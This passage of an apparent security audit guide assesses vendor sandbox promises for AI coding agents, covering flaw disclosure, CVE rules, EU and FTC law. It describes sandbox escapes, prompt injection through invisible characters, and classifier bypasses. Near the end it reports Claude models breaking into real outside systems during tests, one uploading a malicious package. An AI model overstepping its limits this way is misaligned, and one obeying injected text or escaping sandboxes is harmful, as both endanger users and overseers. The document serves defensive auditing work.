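An auditor can also check whether a vendor kept its promises about handling reports. On its October 2025 security page, Cursor committed to acknowledging reports within five business days and publishing the results as advisories on GitHub. The deadline for acknowledging Mindgard's report was 22 December, but Mindgard says it received no confirmation from the security address and had to send follow-ups. The CVE record that INCIBE lists links to Mindgard and a third-party advisory, but not to a Cursor advisory. Cursor announced the fix on its forum instead. On this evidence, Cursor kept neither commitment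 in this case.

### A scale for verdicts

Whatever the vendor's response, the verdict should describe the promise itself.

| Verdict | When to use it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | Evidence from outside the vendor agrees, and no known exception applies | OpenAI's 2025 description of Codex's Linux sandbox, which Simon Willison's analysis matched |
| Supported with stated limits | The promise holds once the vendor's published exceptions are included | Claude Code's current limit on where sandboxed commands can write |
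| Contradicted for named versions | A confirmed flaw broke the promise in those versions | Codex's workspace limit, versions 0.2.0 to 0.38.0 |
| Contradicted by design | The product works as intended, but the promise is still false | AWS's "complete isolation", when its sandbox deliberately allowed lookups |
| Not testable | No observation could settle it, or outsiders can't make the observation | "Helps protect your code and data" |

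The difference between "contradicted for named versions" and "contradicted by design" matters most to a customer deciding what to do. Installing an update solved the problem in the Codex case, but an AWS customer who needed to block lookups had to choose another network mode or wait for AWS to change the product.

### Two sample verdicts

The favourable example concerns Claude Code:

> Anthropic promises in its October 2026 guide that a sandboxed shell command can change files only in the workspace, a temporary folder and folders the user has added. For version 2.1.285 on a Mac, with the sandbox on and no other settings changed, the verdict is "supported with stated limits". The promise doesn't cover Claude's own file tools, local MCP servers or command hooks, and there is an exception for Git projects that use linked worktrees. In auto mode, a classifier may allow a failed command to run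 again outside the sandbox. Anthropic states all of these limits in the guide. Two flaws in earlier versions allowed writes outside the permitted folders. Anthropic published advisories for both and fixed them in 2.1.64 and 2.1.163, so neither counts against this version. The sources checked up to 5 December 2026 contain no later exception, but also no independent test of 2.1.285.

Because the independent test is missing, the verdict names its sources and the date of the last check, so that readers can tell how much work went into calling the claim "supported".

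The unfavourable example concerns Cursor:

Cursor promised in its version 2.0 announcement that sandboxed commands could write to the open workspace and /tmp but not "anywhere else". The verdict is that this claim is contradicted for versions from 2.0 up to, but not including, 3.0 on a Mac with the default sandbox on. The agent could choose a command's working directory and so gain write access outside the workspace (CVE-2026-50548). Cursor confirmed the flaw in an advisory that covers all versions before 3.0, so starting the verdict at 2.0 assumes that the flaw was present when the default sandbox arrived. Cursor declined the report at first and later accepted it. According to Cato, Cursor rejected the report after four days and reopened it three days later. Cursor fixed the flaw 42 days after the report, and the CVE entry appeared 84 days after the fix.

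The other DuneSlide flaw, in Cursor's path check, needs its own verdict.

### Common errors

- Judging a present claim by a fixed flaw. DuneSlide is evidence about Cursor 2.x and about how Cursor handles reports, but it doesn't show that the current sandbox fails.
- Excusing an old claim because the vendor has since fixed the product. People who used Cursor 2.x relied on the promise while it was false.
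- Treating one delay as a vendor's usual speed. SiliconANGLE's *Cyata flags agentic AI supply-chain risk in Cursor remote code execution bug* (2025) reports a Cursor flaw that was patched within two days of its discovery, while the planted-program flaw took more than seven months.
- Treating the first reply as the vendor's final decision. HackerOne reopened Mindgard's report after Mindgard objected to its closure. The auditor should record who made each decision, because staff at a bounty platform may close a report before the vendor's security team has examined it.
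- Counting a payment as proof that a promise was false. A bounty shows that the vendor valued the report, but the auditor still has to compare the finding with the promise's exact wording.

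## What vendors and researchers should disclose

Several entries in the earlier verdicts are incomplete because vendors never published the affected versions, the date of a fix or the limits of a security promise. Following existing disclosure rules would fill some of these gaps, but most of those rules suit software that has version numbers and a single maker, and many agents have neither.

### Deadlines for publication

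In coordinated disclosure, a researcher reports a flaw privately and agrees with the vendor when to publish it. ISO/IEC 29147, the international standard on the subject, covers how vendors should receive reports and publish advisories. It is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it, and it leaves the timing to the people involved.

Anthropic's bounty policy of 7 May 2026 supports researchers' right to publish, but asks them not to reveal even that a flaw exists until Anthropic confirms in writing that they may. The policy sets no deadline for that confirmation. OpenAI (2025) asks researchers to keep details private while it works on a fix. But when OpenAI finds flaws in other companies' software, its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) allows it to publish without the vendor's consent if the vendor has not acted diligently. A researcher who finds a flaw in Codex could reasonably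 ask for the same freedom.

Google Project Zero (2019), a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives vendors 90 days to release a fix. If they meet the deadline, the team publishes the details 30 days after the fix. If they miss it, the team publishes at once, unless a fix is due within another 14 days. When a vendor declines to fix a flaw, the team publishes its report with an assessment of the vendor's reply.

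Since the team introduced the 14-day extension in 2015, vendors have fixed about 97% of reported flaws in time (1,867 of 1,927). The rate may be lower for smaller research groups, because some vendors, as the team acknowledges, handle its reports before other people's.

On that schedule, the public would have learned of DuneSlide by 2 May 2026 instead of 25 June, and of the planted-program flaw in Cursor by 15 March instead of 14 July. The researchers may have chosen part of each delay.

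In July 2025 the team began a further trial, in which it announces the vendor, the product, the report date and the deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw (Willis, 2025). An auditor could then write "one report pending" beside a favourable verdict. The team argues that the notice gives attackers nothing useful, since all complex software has flaws. That seems right for a product as large as Codex, but less so if the notice names a small component. In its policy, Anthropic asks researchers not to give even this much notice.

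### Who decides whether a flaw gets a CVE

The current version of the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) took effect on 25 August. A CNA is an organisation that can assign CVE identifiers, and the one responsible for a product is often its vendor. That CNA gets the first chance to assign an identifier to a flaw in the product. If the flaw is public and the CNA refuses or does not answer within 72 hours, a supervising organisation, called a Root, must decide whether a vulnerability exists and, if it does, direct another CNA to assign the identifier.

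OpenAI declined a CVE for the Docker finding in Codex, and the finding is now public, so Pillar could use this route, though the Root might still agree with OpenAI. Google's route is easier because it promises to issue CVEs on request for any valid vulnerability within its scope. Google classed both of Pillar's July findings in Antigravity as valid, so Pillar should only have to ask if Antigravity is in scope.

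A vendor's own promises can affect whether a flaw gets a CVE. The CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability includes conditions that allow "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy", and its rules mention security claims alongside policies. A precise promise about where commands can write should therefore make it harder to dismiss a flaw that breaks that promise. Getting past "inherently imperfect detection" does not normally count as a vulnerability, so a trick that fools Claude Code's auto-mode classifier would probably get no CVE, while one that gets past its sandbox could.

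Hosted products are a harder case. The CVE Program forbids CNAs from refusing to assign a CVE ID solely because of the type of technology, such as cloud or artificial intelligence. It also has a tag for flaws in products that exist only as hosted services. But OpenAI writes that it will "generally not reserve a CVE ID for server-side issues".

The CVE Program also recommends an identifier when people outside the vendor need to assess their own risk. A customer whose passwords were in a faulty cloud container needs to do that even after OpenAI has fixed the container. This is true even if OpenAI makes this exception for any technology that leaves customers with nothing to install.

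None of these rules requires a vendor to disclose a flaw that only it knows about. OpenAI's CVE policy covers only flaws found outside its normal internal security work, so the company could fix a flaw its own staff found in that work without disclosing it and still follow the policy. Even when an outsider reports such a flaw, users can remain uninformed. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic marked Guan's report of the Claude Code allowlist bypass as a duplicate, which settled the question of a reward but did not inform users about the flaw.

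### One flaw in several products

Under the CVE Program's rules, products that share faulty code share one identifier, and products with the same flaw in different code normally get separate ones. Guan complained that Anthropic issued a CVE for its sandbox runtime but not for Claude Code. If Claude Code was vulnerable because it contained the runtime's code, a second identifier would have broken the rules. Anthropic could instead have listed Claude Code as an affected product in the existing record, where its users would have recognised the name.

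CVE identifiers are harder to assign for weaknesses in a model. Embrace The Red reports that Gemini models follow instructions written in invisible characters, and that products built on Gemini inherit the problem. When a flaw comes from using another product's functions, the CVE Program gives each vulnerable product its own identifier if there is a safe way to use those functions, and otherwise uses one identifier for them all. A coding agent could remove invisible characters before the text reaches the model, which suggests separate identifiers. But it could not remove every visible sentence that might mislead the model, which suggests a single identifier for that weakness.

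A researcher who finds the same flaw in several agents has to coordinate disclosure with several vendors. The Information's *Same Flaw Found in Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot* reports a case involving four. A vendor that publishes before the others have a fix exposes the other vendors' customers. Anthropic promises never to restrict researchers from reporting similar flaws to other companies.

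*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman et al., 2025) proposes standard report forms, disclosure programmes with broad scope and legal protection for researchers, and shared infrastructure that would pass reports about general-purpose AI to everyone affected. The standard form would help an auditor most, since it could require the version and settings that many reports leave out.

The case for sharing confidential reports with other organisations is less clear. Project Zero has seen leaks and slower fixes when vendors do this. Cursor still had its working-directory flaw six months after OpenAI published an advisory about nearly the same mistake in Codex. Sharing a report helps only if the recipient checks its own product for the same flaw.

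### Failures that depend on the model

A model may follow a hidden instruction on one attempt and not on the next, so OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty (2026) requires a prompt injection to work at least 50% of the time. Codex is among the products covered, according to SecurityWeek, and rewards go up to $7,500.

The threshold keeps OpenAI's staff from spending time on results they can't reproduce, but it also excludes attacks that could hurt customers. If an attack works 10% of the time and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries ten times has about a 65% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9^10).

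Researchers can make reports of sandbox flaws easier to check by splitting them into two parts. The first would show what happens once the agent runs the command, using a test that doesn't depend on the model's response. The second would give the model's version, the number of attempts and how often the model ran the command. A vendor could then confirm the flaw even if its own copy of the model refused every time.

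### The EU's reporting duties

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report some security problems to the authorities. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page on these duties, manufacturers must send an early warning within 24 hours, a full notification within 72 hours, and then a final report, which for an exploited vulnerability is due within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available.

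The duty covers severe incidents and actively exploited vulnerabilities. *Frequently Asked Questions*, from the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, counts a vulnerability as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor used it without the system owner's permission. Most findings in this audit come from researchers' demonstrations, which would not meet that test on their own.

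The Act requires manufacturers to send these reports to a national response team and ENISA, and to inform affected users. ENISA adds vulnerabilities to a public European database after the manufacturer has fixed them. From 11 December 2027, when most of the Act takes effect, manufacturers will also have to publish information about vulnerabilities they have fixed, whether or not anyone exploited them. They may delay publication in justified cases to give users time to update. For products the Act covers, this should make silent fixes much harder to defend.

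Hosted agents may be exempt from these duties. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of guidance that the Commission adopted in July, says that software that runs remotely is usually outside the Act. Programs that developers install, such as Claude Code and the local version of Codex, appear to be covered. Free software can also be covered if its supplier uses it to earn money from other products, so publishing Codex's source code doesn't necessarily exempt it.

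A vendor's cloud service can also count as part of an installed product. According to SCHUTZWERK's *The new CRA guidance in practice*, the service must process data at a distance, the product must need it for at least one function, and the manufacturer must have developed it or been responsible for its development. Claude Cowork's cloud sandbox plausibly meets all three conditions when someone uses it through Anthropic's desktop app. A customer who uses only the website may have no installed product for the sandbox to be part of. The same flaw could therefore be reportable because of one customer's set-up but not another's. The Commission's guidance is not binding, so a court could disagree with it.

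### What vendors should publish

#### A threat model

A vendor should state, before anyone reports a flaw, which attackers its sandbox is meant to stop. In the Armadin case, one sentence on whether Cowork's network limits applied to other programs on the host would have settled much of the dispute.

Anthropic's bounty policy contains a good example of a specific exclusion. When a user lets Claude Code accept edits automatically, it can change any file in the working folder, and other software may run those files. Anthropic considers that the user's responsibility. The policy states the setting and the consequence, but few developers will look for this in a document written for bounty hunters, so Anthropic should put the exclusion beside the setting.

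A vendor could abuse this proposal by excluding nearly everything, but a customer who sees a very long list of exclusions can choose another product. Vendors also have another reason to be open. The CVE Program recommends treating defaults as vulnerabilities if they are surprising or poorly documented, but not necessarily if they are consistently documented and widely known.

#### A list of what lies outside the sandbox

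Cohen and colleagues suggest seven questions that buyers should ask. Vendors can answer some of them much more fully than others:

| Pillar's question | What a vendor can realistically answer |
|---|---|
| What can the agent write? | A full list of permitted and protected paths |
| Which programs on the host trust what it writes? | The vendor's own programs and those in common editors |
| Which local services can it reach? | The default, and which settings change it |
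| Which commands skip approval, and why? | A full list if the rules are fixed; an error rate if a classifier decides |
| Does the policy check names, paths or actual effects? | A full answer |
| Can the product tell the user's files from the agent's? | Yes or no, with exceptions |
| What does the product record when a trusted program runs something the agent wrote? | An answer for the vendor's own programs only |

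The last two questions favour Pillar's own product, and the list leaves out some basic ones. A buyer should also ask which internet destinations the agent can reach, what happens if the sandbox fails to start, who can approve a command that runs outside it, and which product version the answers apply to.

Vendors should publish the answers in their documentation. A private reply to a large customer doesn't help a developer working alone, and other people can't check whether it is true.

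#### Dated changes to claims

In an earlier version of its security page for Claude Code, Anthropic wrote that write operations were "strictly confined to the project scope". The current version is much more accurate. Anthropic now says that the boundary around the working folder "is a permission prompt", and that a command the user approves can write anywhere the user's account can, unless the sandbox is on.

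Readers can't tell from the new wording alone when Anthropic made the change, or whether it changed the product or only corrected the description. Anthropic could explain both in a dated note at the bottom of the page. Vendors edit their documentation often, so these notes should cover only changes to what the sandbox includes, its defaults and its exceptions. The CVE Program similarly lists significant revisions to its own rules and leaves out typo fixes, although its latest entry has a placeholder instead of a date.

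Anthropic may pay $100 for a report that leads it to document a security risk. Each payment corresponds to a gap in the documentation, so Anthropic already has much of the material for a list of these gaps.

#### Notices about hosted fixes

Notices about hosted services have to rely on dates, which the CVE Program accepts in its records. A useful notice for an imaginary product might read:

> From 3 March to 9 April, code in a cloud session could connect to destinations outside the customer's allowlist. We fixed this for all customers on 9 April. Our logs show no such connections, but they go back only to 20 March. Customers who ran sessions before 20 March should replace any keys those sessions held.

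In a security notice, a vendor should tell customers whether they were exposed, what it doesn't know and what to do next. A vendor that updates its service several times a day can't send a notice about every correction, but it should send one when a flaw made a published promise false or when customers may need to act.

### What researchers should publish

Researchers should give the vendor private notice and a deadline before they publish. They should also state what they or their employer sells and give the exact conditions under which the attack worked, including the product version, the operating system, every setting they changed, and anything the user had to do. For example, the public record of Cursor's Docker flaw omits a network setting, which makes it look as if more users were exposed than actually were.

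The researcher should also describe what the agent did in the test, because a harmless demonstration can exaggerate the risk. Rehberger explains on Embrace The Red that a model may follow a hidden instruction to open a calculator but refuse to download and run a stranger's program. To show a realistic attack on Antigravity, Rehberger had to overcome that refusal.

Rehberger published these findings about a week after Google released Antigravity, which is very early by Project Zero's standards. The timing was defensible because several of the flaws were already known and users could protect themselves by changing settings. Rehberger recommended those settings and withheld the text of the attacks.

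### The argument over full detail

Project Zero publishes technical details and demonstration code. Defenders can use the code to test whether a fix works and to recognise an attack, and other researchers can build on the method. Attackers study security updates and quickly work out what changed, so withholding the details may mainly keep defenders uninformed.

This kind of detail is clearly useful for agent sandboxes. Cursor's first attempt to protect git's settings left a gap, and a developer with a working example of the original attack can more easily look for other gaps.

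The main objection to publishing an attack is that criminals can copy it. Project Zero answers that its demonstration code usually covers only one part of an attack, and that making it usable takes considerable skill. This answer is much weaker for agents, because the important part of a prompt injection may be a paragraph of ordinary text, and several of the flaws in this audit needed only a file in the wrong place. Project Zero itself says that attackers prefer to wait for some kinds of bugs to be disclosed, including design and logic flaws, because these take little extra work to exploit.

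The best compromise is to publish in stages. At first, the researcher can name the promise that failed, the affected versions, the conditions and the cause, which is enough for an auditor to write a verdict and for a user to decide whether to update. The researcher should send the working attack immediately to the vendor, and to any other vendor with a similar flaw. The researcher can publish a harmless test once most users have had time to update. Withholding the exact text of a prompt injection for longer does defenders little harm, because blocking one wording doesn't stop an attacker from writing another.

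This approach is weaker if the vendor refuses to act, because the vendor may call a vague report unproven and customers can't judge who is right. Before deciding whether to release the attack itself, the researcher could then let an independent expert reproduce it and publish the result.

### Legal responsibility for false claims

In November 2020, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law against deceptive business practices, announced a settlement with the video-meeting company Zoom. The FTC alleged that since at least 2016 Zoom had advertised "end-to-end" encryption, in which only the participants hold the keys, while keeping keys that could have given it access to customers' meetings.

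The settlement prohibited Zoom from misrepresenting its security and required a security programme with regular outside assessments. Zoom did not admit the allegations and paid no fine. Two of the five commissioners dissented, partly because the settlement did nothing for the customers who had relied on the claim.

Zoom's encryption worked as designed, but the company described it falsely. The closest match in this audit is AWS's promise of "complete isolation" for a sandbox in which it deliberately allowed name lookups. The FTC would have a weaker case against a promise that was false because of a bug the vendor didn't know about, such as Cursor's statement that commands could not write "anywhere else". The FTC doesn't have to prove intent to deceive, but a company that had tested its claim and corrected it promptly would have a better defence.

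Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement on deception, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choice, and accurate text further down may not make up for a false headline. The point about headlines is relevant to Anthropic's broad sentence about "specific directories", which came before a narrower explanation. But the policy also takes the intended audience into account, and developers may read further than the general public. An auditor can record that the sentence was too broad without calling it unlawful.

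Legal risk could make vendors' claims vaguer, because a lawyer may prefer "helps protect" to a precise promise that a researcher can disprove. Vague wording does not remove the legal risk, since the FTC can also act on what a claim implies. Still, auditors should give credit for precise claims, or vendors will have little reason to make them.

### Test environments and outside assessors

Vendors can also be wrong about the sandboxes they use themselves. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models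 had recklessly discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

The incidents happened in test environments, so they don't contradict any promise about Claude Code or Cowork. But they show why a vendor should test its isolation instead of relying on a description of the set-up. Trying to reach an outside server before each test would probably have revealed the connection.

Anthropic and OpenAI have since given outsiders more access. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with its own scope. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

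Earlier work of this kind focused on the models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk that agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers' intentions. OpenAI describes earlier outside tests of GPT-5 for abilities such as deception and offensive hacking. Neither assessment shows whether the sandbox in a customer's copy of Codex blocks a forbidden write.

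For the new arrangements, an auditor should therefore enter "not stated" under product sandboxes unless a published scope includes them. Assessors with inside access could check claims that customers can't, such as whether Anthropic destroys each cloud sandbox and keeps different organisations' data apart. A vendor that wants credit for these claims could add them to an assessor's scope and publish the scope and the result.
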